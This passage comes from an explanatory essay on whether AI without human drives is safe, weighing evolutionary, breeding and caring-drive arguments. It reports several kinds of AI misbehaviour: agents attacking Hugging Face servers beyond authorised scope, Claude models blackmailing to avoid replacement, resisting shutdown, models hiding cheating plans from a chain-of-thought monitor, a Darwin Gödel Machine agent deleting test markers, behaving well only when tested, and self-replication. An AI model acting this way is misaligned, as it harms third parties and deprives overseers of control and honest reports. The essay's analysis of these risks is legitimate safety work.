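The investigators could not experiment on the main model either, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. They could not remove the scorer or the other agents to see what changed, as Anthropic had done by removing the threat of replacement. According to The Decoder, METR had urged companies before the report came out to investigate both the "motives" behind such incidents and how training had produced them. The investigation covered only the motives.

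### Did the scenarios create the motives?

Some researchers think that experiments like Anthropic's reveal more about the scenario than about the model. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK institute, compare research on scheming AI to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and often lacked proper controls. Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in the AI research, along with a habit of describing models as if they had human minds.

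Anthropic's office scenario is contrived. A handful of emails give the model everything it needs for blackmail, and it has only a few hours to act. Anthropic admitted that putting so many important details side by side may have made blackmail an unusually obvious choice, and that the models may have used those details because the story seemed to call for it.

In one of its follow-up tests, the researchers told the models not to use people's private affairs as leverage. Blackmail became less common but did not stop, so ambiguity about whether blackmail was allowed cannot explain all of it. In another, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in under 7 per cent of those where it concluded that it was being tested.

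If the model had been playing along with an obvious fiction, the figures should have gone the other way. But the researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, and a model that suspects a test may behave well to pass it. That possibility also makes improvements in newer models harder to interpret. The released Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, may have behaved well because it was trained better or because it recognised a test that has become famous.

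The objection about ambiguity is strongest for the shutdown tests, where clearer instructions removed most of the resistance. It also explains part of what happened at the UK institute. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive outsiders, and in several runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But the institute reports that agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

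The rule against attacking Hugging Face was clear, and agents repeated it in their own notes, so ambiguity explains very little of why they attacked. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another admitted that the attack was outside the intended scope and gave its reasons for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it."

Role-play is harder to rule out. Nobody wrote a plot for these agents, but OpenAI had asked them to act as hackers, and they called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective", as in science fiction. Perhaps they were continuing a story about brilliant hackers. Even so, Hugging Face lost control of real servers. If an impossible exam question can draw an agent into such a story, the lack of a motive behind the role doesn't make the agent safe.

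The sceptics have a stronger argument when they say that the settings were unusual. Both OpenAI and the UK institute had switched off filters that normally block dangerous requests, and both had set tasks about breaking into computers. OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model tried to compromise the surrounding systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software it runs with in ChatGPT.

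A reduction of that size matters a great deal for one person using one chatbot, but it protects less well when a company runs thousands of agents. If 1,000 agents out of 20,000 would have attacked another company's systems, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 10, and at Hugging Face a single agent found the way in that hundreds of others then used.

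## Could competition between AI systems breed selfish drives?

None of the agents in those tests and incidents seemed to want rank for its own sake, but their successors might if companies keep copying whichever systems beat the competition. Premise 2 of the comforting argument, that an artificial mind has no evolved drives, may then be true only of the early generations.

### From competition to selfishness

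The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gave this worry its best-known form. He starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection:

1. Individuals differ from one another (variation).
2. Later individuals resemble earlier ones (retention).
3. Some kinds spread faster than others (differential fitness).

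None of these conditions requires genes, so they can hold for things that are not alive. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Users abandoned Internet Explorer because it was slow and insecure, and Microsoft switched to a browser built on the same technology as a rival browser, Google's Chrome.

AI systems also meet the conditions for natural selection. Companies adapt them to different jobs, so they vary. Developers build new systems by modifying old ones, reusing their training data or imitating competitors' systems, so later systems resemble earlier ones. Customers adopt some systems and drop others.

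Hendrycks then argues that competition could spread selfish systems even if nobody wants them, because each company need only want to keep up with its rivals. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has, plus some illegal ones, so it will sometimes make more money, and other companies will copy it. An agent that only appears useful may also sell well, and one that persuades its owners not to switch it off will last longer. Hendrycks therefore thinks one careful developer cannot solve the problem, since less careful developers would win the customers. He also expects AI to evolve quickly, because a program can copy and edit itself in minutes, while a human generation takes decades.

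He uses "selfish" for any behaviour that helps a system's own design spread at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. Male lions that kill their rivals' cubs are selfish in this sense, and an AI system that takes over somebody's job often is too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, applies the word even to AI that helps people build cleverer systems they understand less well.

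By that standard, a payroll program that replaces a clerk is selfish, though it wants nothing. So even if Hendrycks is right about which systems will spread, that does not mean they will have a drive to survive or dominate. Selection would also have to favour such a drive over a set of habits that merely make a system sell. Selection did favour such drives in animals, but AI systems may evolve under very different conditions.

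### Spaniels and wolves

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but object that dog breeding does too. Puppies vary, they resemble their parents, and some have more offspring than others. Yet breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from mating, and this ruthless competition produced gentle dogs such as spaniels. Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include dog breeding, but his conclusion that it favors selfishness fits only evolution in the wild.

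To explain the difference, Boudry and Friederich borrow the idea of *Darwinian spaces* from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In 2009 he proposed asking how Darwinian a process is, not just whether it is Darwinian. Each process has a place in an imaginary space with several dimensions. These include how accurately offspring copy their parents, how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck, and how smooth the "fitness landscape" is, meaning whether small changes in design usually make small differences to success.

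Wild animals are close to the most Darwinian corner of this space. An empire that grows at its neighbours' expense but never has offspring is further away, and so are most computer viruses, which copy themselves without changing. Boudry and Friederich place AI some way off too:

| Dimension | Wild animals | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Where new variants come from | Mostly small, undirected genetic changes | Often large changes that engineers make on purpose |
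| Where individuals get their traits | Their parents | Any design that developers can copy, including a competitor's |
| What decides which variants multiply | Survival and mating | The choices of developers, customers and regulators |

The first two rows matter because natural selection builds complicated traits by accumulating small improvements within a line of descent. A slight tendency towards self-preservation has less chance to build up if engineers keep mixing designs and starting over. The last row matters most because people can choose docile systems, much as Heylighen expects them to choose useful ones.

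Boudry and Friederich use "domesticated" to mean only that people control a system's reproduction. They do not claim that a domesticated system must be safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

They also consider whether competition might leave people no choice. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. Security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to expensive settlements that helped bankrupt Pan Am. These examples are a good reason to doubt that competition always erodes safety. But plane crashes are widely reported, whereas a customer may never learn that an AI agent concealed a mistake. The agent may also harm someone other than the customer, as happened at Hugging Face, which gives the customer less reason to complain.

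### Breeding foxes for tameness

In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev and his colleague Lyudmila Trut began the most famous test of breeding for docility, starting with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms. An experimenter offered each cub food while trying to stroke it, and noted whether it bit, fled or came closer. The researchers bred only the tamest foxes, usually fewer than 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females. They did not train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that any change would come from inheritance.

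By the tenth generation, 18 per cent of the fox cubs were in the tamest class, which whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. The share reached 35 per cent by the twentieth generation. In 1999, after 30 to 35 generations and about 45,000 foxes, Trut put it at 70 to 80 per cent. The researchers also bred a separate line for aggression towards people, and those foxes became fiercer.

In 2019 the biologist Kathryn Lord and her colleagues pointed out that Belyaev had started with farm foxes rather than wild ones. They descended from animals bred on Canadian farms since the late nineteenth century. Some of the floppy ears and patchy coats that made the experiment famous may therefore have had nothing to do with selection for tameness. This criticism weakens the claim that tameness brings a set of physical changes with it, and it means the foxes had a head start toward tameness. It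 does not overturn the finding that selection made them tamer.

Farmers have long castrated bulls and stallions to make them easier to handle. The effect isn't inherited, so they have to castrate the males of each new generation. Breeding for tameness changes what the young inherit, so it can produce tame foxes without castration.

The argument that AI would be harmless because it lacks hormones and drives relies on something like castration. Boudry and Friederich rely instead on selective breeding, which works only while breeders keep choosing docile animals. Castration also prevents reproduction, so a herd of geldings cannot evolve. To get the same protection from AI, people would have to prevent it from copying itself, which a lack of hormones does not do.

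### How close is AI to running wild?

In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI" in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They mean AI whose parts, ways of learning and conditions of use can evolve. According to the abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. The difference is much like that between spaniels, which people bred, and wolves, which evolved in the wild. The two camps disagree about how close AI is to the "ecosystem" scenario.

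In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers the trio's main objections to his work with Friederich. One objection is that farmers breed animals for things like milk and fur, which do not make them harder to control, while developers will breed AI for intelligence, "closing the very gap that enables human control". Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But chess programs are a poor comparison because they represent only the board.

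The foxes are better evidence for Boudry, since Belyaev selected directly for a friendly temperament and got it. But he was not also selecting for cleverness, and a very clever fox might have learned to act friendly only when it was being tested.

The trio also object that AI has no single breeder. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights. A social media platform may favour versions that keep people scrolling, and criminals may favour versions that are good at breaking into computers. Boudry answers that thousands of dog breeders also had different aims, and that this kind of harm comes from human intentions rather than blind evolution. He is right about the cause, but it makes little difference to the victim of a break-in.

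Deception is the hardest problem for the breeding analogy. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour alone, and that behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that people successfully bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing about genes.

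He adds that real deception requires something to gain. A moth with misleading wing markings does not know it is fooling birds, but its genes spread if the birds leave it alone. A language model in use gains nothing comparable, so Boudry thinks it only appears to deceive, just as a model that declares its love only appears to be in love. He and Friederich had also argued that a system would hide its selfishness from its breeders only if it was already selfish, which makes the argument circular.

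The moth example suggests an argument that avoids both replies. Developers choose between versions of a model before they release one, and they are more likely to keep a version whose faults they fail to notice. Faults that are hard to see can therefore spread even if no version has a drive to survive.

### When breeders reward hidden faults

Whether a tendency to hide mistakes spreads among AI agents depends partly on how often testers catch it. Suppose 1 agent in 100 is a "hider" with this tendency. Hiders' records look cleaner, so in each generation customers order 10 per cent more copies of a hider than of an honest agent. Testers catch and discard a share *d* of the hiders before anyone copies them. The ratio of hiders to honest agents then changes by a factor of 1.1 × (1 − *d*) in each generation.

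| Share of hiders that testers catch | What happens to the hiders |
|---|---|
| None | They outnumber honest agents after 49 generations |
| 5% | They outnumber honest agents after 105 generations |
| 20% | They fall to about 0.3% of all agents after 10 generations |

Testers can keep hiders from spreading if they catch more than 1 in 11, which supports Boudry's view that even imperfect breeders can keep a trait down. If a company released four versions a year, 49 generations would take more than twelve years, but an automated process could produce that many much faster. The calculation also assumes that all hiders are equally easy to catch. If some are better at hiding, the testers will remove the clumsy ones first and then catch a smaller share of those that remain.

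Something similar has already happened in training. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever a monitor detected it planning, in its chain of thought, to cheat on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated often but no longer wrote down its intention, because it could avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by hiding its plans.

A second case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which the trio cite as a sign that AI is moving towards an ecosystem. This system picks a programming agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version of it, and tests the result. Boudry rightly points out that this is still breeding, because people set the tests. But its developers reported that, when they bred agents to stop falsely claiming to have run tools, they caught one line getting a perfect score by removing the markers that the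 test used to detect such claims.

### Systems that copy themselves

Selective breeding of AI systems ends when people lose control of how the systems reproduce. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and agree with Hendrycks that it would be dangerous. Like Heylighen, they worry that if systems copied themselves without supervision, selection among the copies could produce real drives for survival and dominance.

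In 2025 researchers at Fudan University in China reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could make a working copy of themselves. Müller and colleagues cite this work, along with a 2026 study in which language models broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They acknowledge that neither result came from evolution.

AI systems that copy themselves would evolve only if the copies differed in ways that affected how well they spread, and if they passed those differences on. An agent could create such differences without retraining its weights, for example by rewriting the instructions and notes it gives to the next copy.

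Selfish behaviour can appear in programs that start with no drives. Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a sealed digital world in which small programs competed for memory and processing time. He started it with a program of 80 instructions that only copied itself, with occasional errors. Before long there were parasites of 45 instructions, which had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' code instead. They took resources from other programs even though they were far too simple to want anything.

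Nothing like Tierra seems to have happened yet with capable AI on the open internet. The attack on Hugging Face, where hundreds of agents picked up methods from one another, may be the closest thing to a spread that no human chose. But OpenAI had launched all of those agents, and none of them had offspring. Müller and colleagues write that evolvable systems "may just be at the first steps".

People could also lose control in a less Darwinian way, by letting AI systems design their successors. Boudry and Friederich argue that this would not be blind selection, because an intelligent system would plan the changes. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, a 2026 paper, similarly separates Darwinian evolution from "agent-directed evolution", in which agents control where the search for improvements goes. But planned selection produces docile systems only if the selector aims for docility, and people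 could not count on an AI system to do that.

### If some systems did go feral

Boudry expects that somebody will eventually release self-copying AI, by accident or on purpose, and he accepts the trio's warning that it would be hard to get rid of. Antibiotics that kill most bacteria leave the resistant ones to multiply, and attempts to delete self-copying AI would likewise spare the copies best at avoiding deletion.

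He doubts that this would be the end of the world. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and decades of struggle between computer viruses and antivirus software have not led to catastrophe. He expects docile AI systems to hunt down the feral ones. The record of computer viruses is less reassuring than he suggests, because he and Friederich had described most viruses as copying without variation. People have little experience of fighting software that evolves and plans.

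Despite these disagreements, Boudry endorses the trio's proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) think that regulators will first need a reproducible way to measure when a system has become able to evolve. They would assess the whole system a model runs in, because a model that cannot evolve alone may be able to once it has tools, a memory and permission to start new copies.

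## Would caring drives make an artificial mind safer?

Belyaev's tamest foxes stopped biting people and also became affectionate. The argument that a mind without human hormones and drives would be harmless is a reason to expect that it won't attack people, but not that it will like them. If anger and ambition come from hormones and evolved brain circuits, then presumably so do compassion, guilt, shame and the fear of punishment.

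Pity, guilt, shame and fear prevent a great deal of harm. A mugger might let go of a stranger's phone because the stranger starts to cry. He might also stop because he remembers how guilty he felt last time, imagines his mother finding out, or dreads going to prison. Taking away his anger would not stop him from robbing people. If he lost all four of these feelings and still wanted the phone, he would have very little reason to leave the stranger alone.

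A eunuch keeps these restraints, and Wassersug found that he cried more at other people's sorrows. A psychopath is a closer human comparison than a eunuch for a mind with no human feelings at all.

### People with weaker restraints

Psychologists use "psychopathy" for a group of traits that includes callousness, shallow emotions and a lack of remorse, often together with impulsiveness. "Sociopath" is a looser word for someone with much the same traits.

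In 1957 the American psychologist David Lykken had people learn a long sequence of lever presses in which some of the wrong levers gave an electric shock. Psychopathic participants learned the sequence about as well as others but were worse at avoiding the shocks. In 1970 Frank Schmauk ran a similar experiment and found that psychopathic participants avoided mistakes as well as anyone when a mistake cost them money. They seem to have lacked fear of pain but could still learn from losing something they wanted. A machine without fear might respond to penalties in the same way, as the robot with the off switch did, but only to those it expected.

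Psychopaths usually know what other people consider wrong. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked 109 prisoners to sort acts that are wrong in themselves from acts that only break a rule. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores did about as well as the rest. These men understood the rules and had broken them, which counts against Pinker's suggestion that a clever machine would be safe because it would understand what people meant.

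Psychopathy is also associated with planned aggression. Michael Woodworth and Stephen Porter studied 125 Canadian men imprisoned for homicide and reported in 2002 that 93 per cent of the killings by psychopaths were mainly instrumental, compared with 48 per cent of those by the other men.

In 2014, David Vachon and colleagues combined the research on empathy and aggression and found a correlation of only −0.11, about as weak as the correlations for testosterone. This casts doubt on the idea that empathy keeps most people peaceful. But most of these studies compare people who have more or less empathy, so they provide little evidence about a mind that has none. The same caution applies to the testosterone results.

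Psychopaths are an imperfect comparison for machines. They do much of their harm to get money, sex and excitement, whereas a machine's goal may be to book a flight. Many psychopaths are also impulsive, which helps the police catch them, but a machine could be patient. And a language model has learned from writing that reflects people's consciences as well as their crimes. Claude blackmailed more often when Anthropic's researchers weakened its "nervous" vector, so it apparently had some hesitation about blackmail beforehand.

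### Mothers and babies

The best-known proposal to give machines a caring drive comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. He presented it at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) describes the maternal instinct as his answer to AI's goal of getting more control. According to Fortune (2025), he also expects a superintelligent system to have a strong desire to survive, so people will no longer be able to control the technology.

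Hinton rejects LeCun's picture of people as the bosses of a brilliant staff. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports his view that trying to keep machines permanently subservient won't work. He told CNN, as quoted by illuminem, "if it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me". The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He compares people to the baby, unlike the comforting argument, which compares the machine to an infant.

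A superintelligent machine might edit out its own maternal instinct. Hinton, quoted in SaskToday, answers that most caring AI mothers would keep the instinct because they would not want people to die. His argument relies on instrumental convergence, which includes an agent's tendency to protect its final goals. Bostrom warned about this tendency, but it would protect people if the agent's goal were their welfare. It would also protect a mistaken idea of their welfare, so developers would have to get the instinct right before the machine became powerful enough to resist correction.

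When Hinton made the proposal, he put the odds that AI would wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. In December 2025 he told CNN that he was probably more worried than two years earlier, because AI had improved faster than he expected at reasoning and at deceiving people.

According to a TechCentral.ie column, the philosopher Paul Thagard doubts that a machine could have maternal instincts, because in humans they depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. The column adds that machines can at best simulate caring, and that a simulation guarantees nothing once incentives change.

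Thagard's objection uses premise 2 of the comforting argument to challenge the hope that a machine would care about people, rather than the fear that it would be aggressive. If a machine cannot love because it has no hormones, it cannot hate either, and people who accept the argument about aggression should also expect the machine to feel no affection.

Biology gives Thagard's objection only partial support. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, asks whether a maternal instinct exists at all, and experiments on rats suggest that care has more than one source. Hormones at the end of pregnancy make a mother rat care for her pups at once. But in 1967 Jay Rosenblatt reported that virgin females, females without ovaries and castrated males also began to lick pups and carry them back to the nest after several days with them. The hormones speed up the behaviour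 but are not necessary for it. All these rats still had mammalian brains, so the experiments do not answer that part of Thagard's objection.

To be safe, a machine would need only an internal state that reliably made it protect people, whether or not it felt any tenderness. A harder problem is that a chatbot can sound motherly because users reward that tone, so the tone is little evidence of what it would do if helping people meant failing at its task.

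A real maternal drive could cause other problems. Mothers decide when babies sleep and what they eat, often even when the baby cries in protest. A mother bear that is gentle with her cubs is extremely dangerous to hikers. Like Russell's coffee robot, a machine that cared for people would also have a reason to stay switched on, because it couldn't care for them once it was off. Its owner would find it harder to argue with than a robot that only wanted to fetch coffee.

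### Adding up discomfort

LeCun replied to Hinton on LinkedIn within days. He described the maternal instinct as a simplified version of his own plan, which is to build AI that can act only to complete the objectives people give it, subject to built-in guardrails. He said the guardrails would include submission to humans, empathy, and many simpler rules such as not running people over. He compared them to the instincts that evolution gave animals.

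He had set out the design in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The part most relevant here is the *intrinsic cost module*, which turns the state of the world into a single number for the machine's discomfort. Low battery power or damage to a limb raises the number, and the happiness of a person nearby might lower it. The module is hard-wired so that learning cannot gradually corrupt it.

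When the machine plans, it goes through these steps:

1. A perception system estimates the current state of the world.
2. The world model predicts the states that a possible series of actions would lead to.
3. The intrinsic cost module scores the discomfort in those states.
4. A second component, the *critic*, which learns from experience, estimates the discomfort that would come later.
5. The planner looks for the actions with the lowest total.

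The machine's whole character therefore depends on what engineers put into the module. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) collects every specific detail LeCun's paper gives about the module's contents. The details about kindness are a few phrases, such as seeking human company, enjoying praise and finding people's pain unpleasant. Byrnes argues that nobody yet knows how to turn such phrases into code that would produce a kind machine.

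To show why, he guesses at how engineers might try. They could film a robot's surroundings and pay people to rate each frame out of 10 for whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether they are happy, and so on. They could then train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it and install it in the module. Byrnes imagines a robot that straps people to beds and keeps them on heroin, so that they thank it deliriously. Here are his ratings for that scene beside some invented ones for an honest day's work in a hospital:

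| What the network rates | Honest hospital work | People drugged in bed |
|---|---|---|
| Interacting with humans | 8 | 10 |
| Humans nearby are happy | 4 | 10 |
| In human company | 9 | 10 |
| Receiving praise | 3 | 10 |
| Humans nearby are in pain (subtracted) | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 40 |

Byrnes admits that a high score does not prove the robot would seek heroin. He expects his own brain would score heroin very highly, and he isn't trying to get any. But the module contains nothing that would count against a plan to get it.

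Adding a line about drugs would fix this example but not the more general problem. The network and the critic both learn from ordinary scenes and then have to judge unfamiliar ones, so both will make mistakes. The planner searches for plans with unusually low cost, and these include plans that score well by mistake. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that enjoys films of happy people because they fool the network, starts making its own, and discovers that certain odd textures fool the network even better.

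Searching through many plans makes rare mistakes common. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is harmful but, because of an error, scores better than any good plan. A machine that picks a plan at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of choosing a harmful one. If it compares 1,000 independent plans and picks the one with the best score, the chance is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 per cent. With 5,000 plans it is over 99 per cent. A slightly faulty conscience would therefore be more dangerous in a machine that compares more plans.

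The module would also contain drives that conflict with the caring ones. In his paper, LeCun suggests hunger, pain and curiosity. A robot that dislikes a low battery has a reason to flatter people into recharging it, and a stronger reason to secure a power supply that nobody can withhold. Curiosity may be impossible to leave out. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun describes it as taking an action because its outcome is uncertain, then correcting the world model, as babies of about eight months do when they keep throwing toys off a highchair. A powerful machine could do serious harm this way, for example by turning off a hospital's electricity to see what happens.

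Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI without human social instincts would be like a species of high-functioning sociopaths. One proposal is to treat such machines well, since people feel hunger and pain and still make lovely colleagues. Byrnes replies that people also have drives towards friendship and kindness. Sociopaths get hungry too, but treating them kindly does not make them kind in return, though they may pretend to be while it is useful.

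Readers of Byrnes's post suggested fixes. One pointed out that LeCun's module would judge the world model's internal representations rather than raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might reduce the errors, but thought it would make the labelling harder. If someone feels physically well but is miserable, the people doing the labelling would have to know whether a given representation was about the physical health or the misery. The representations would also keep changing as the machine learned, while the module stayed fixed. Byrnes sees some promise in making the machine avoid unfamiliar plans, but the obvious ways of doing this would also stop it from inventing anything.

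LeCun could fairly answer that his paper was a sketch, and that every other part of the design was just as vague. Byrnes accepts that kindness can be built into a mind somehow, as it is in human brains. But he thinks engineers should solve this part first, because knowing how to build a capable machine is dangerous without knowing how to make it kind. He adds that kindness might require a human body and a childhood among humans.

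His argument concerns machines that learn by planning and reward, and he says that aligning language models is a rather different job. A language model starts with a detailed picture of kindness from human writing, so its developers do not have to define kindness from scratch. They still have to make the model act on it, and when they use rewards to do that, errors in the scoring become a problem again.

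### McCarthy's case for unemotional robots

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought designers should leave out human-like emotions. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), he argued that a useful robot would need to know a good deal about its own mind, such as when it lacked the information to answer a question. He wanted to copy this part of human consciousness but not the emotional part. The blog post *Giving Artificial Intelligence the (Freudian) Slip* (2011) reproduces his reasons.

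McCarthy held that emotions work by changing which ideas come to mind. Anger brings up thoughts about its target and ways to attack him. Hormones and similar chemicals make whole classes of beliefs accessible at once. This mechanism suits simple animals, and people inherited it from them. It interferes with reasoning because a conclusion can depend on what a person fails to think of. A guard robot that saw a man climbing through a window would conclude that he was a burglar, unless it also remembered that the owner had lost his keys that morning. A frightened robot might think only of burglars and not remember the keys.

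He therefore wanted a robot's reactions to dangerous people to be ordinary goals that it could weigh against its others. He accepted that engineers could build panic, for example by storing a number for the level of fear and letting that number control what entered the robot's short-term memory. But he thought this would take special effort, so he rejected Sloman and Croucher's claim that intelligent robots would have emotions automatically.

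Language models have made that part of his case look dated. Their developers made no special effort to give them anything like fear or desperation, but Anthropic found such states anyway. But his advice may be better than his prediction, because the "desperate" vector behaves much as McCarthy feared an emotion would, making blackmail more likely when it is strong.

McCarthy also worried about how people would treat emotional machines. If a robot looked sad or bored, people, starting with children, would respond to it as a person, and the robot would end up with some status in society. "Human society is complicated enough already," he wrote. A motherly AI would have this effect, and it would be harder to switch off a machine that people loved.

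One of his recommendations was that a robot's subgoals should always serve the larger goals behind them. He noticed that children learn ideas of good and bad to please their parents, and that these ideas later become independent of that purpose, which he did not want to happen in robots. The rule is a sensible precaution against an agent that keeps collecting passwords after its task is over. But the process it would prevent also gives many adults a conscience. A woman who returns a lost wallet long after her parents have died is following a subgoal that no longer serves its original purpose, and few people would want to change that.

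McCarthy later explored the difference between caring and acting caringly in a short story, *The Robot and the Baby* (2004). A household robot tells a neglectful, addicted mother that her baby will die without human love, and she tells the robot to love him itself. The law requires robots not to resemble people, and this one cannot love. It calculates that pretending to love the baby is the best way to keep him alive, so it pretends, and he begins to eat. The pretence works because the robot's goals already include keeping the baby alive.

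### Three designs and one full flight

McCarthy's robot suggests an alternative to giving a mind caring drives or no drives at all. Developers can train a system to follow principles, such as telling the truth and staying out of other people's computers, without trying to make it fond of anyone.

Some evidence suggests that such training works. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported training models to reason about written rules against covert action. In their tests, o3's rate of secretly withholding or distorting information fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The trained models also recognised more often that they were in a test, which probably explains part of the improvement. Knowing a rule does not ensure that an agent follows it, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face could state the rule they were breaking. A principle restrains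 an agent only if it outweighs the reward for ignoring it, and a principle that reliably does so is close to a drive.

An AI travel agent could get its user onto a full flight to Lisbon by cancelling a stranger's booking. An agent without human drives would do so if its only goal were to complete the task. A rule against changing other people's bookings would prevent the cancellation, but the agent might still send the stranger a false message about a delay if no rule covered that.

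The caring agent's choice depends on whom it cares about. In 1995, Daniel Batson and colleagues told volunteers about Sheri, a ten-year-old with a terminal illness, and let them move her up a waiting list for help, ahead of children who needed it more or had waited longer. About a third of those asked to stay objective moved her up, compared with almost three-quarters of those asked to imagine how she felt. An agent that has spent an hour reading its user's anxious messages, and knows the stranger only as a booking number, could likewise unfairly favor the user out of kindness.

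| Design | What it would prevent | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| No human drives | Harm from rage, revenge or love of rank | Nothing counts against harming people when it helps with the task |
| Caring drives | Indifference to people, including in situations nobody foresaw | A wrong measure of welfare, favouritism, overprotection, resistance to shutdown |
| Trained principles | The kinds of harm that the rules describe | Gaps in the rules, rewards that outweigh them, good behaviour only in tests |

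Leaving out human drives prevents less harm than giving the agent principles or affection. Principles are easier to check than affection because people can read the rules and test whether the agent follows them. Care would matter most in situations the rules don't cover. Developers can combine the two. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 contains a short list of absolute prohibitions and states the company's hope that Claude will care about the people it deals with.
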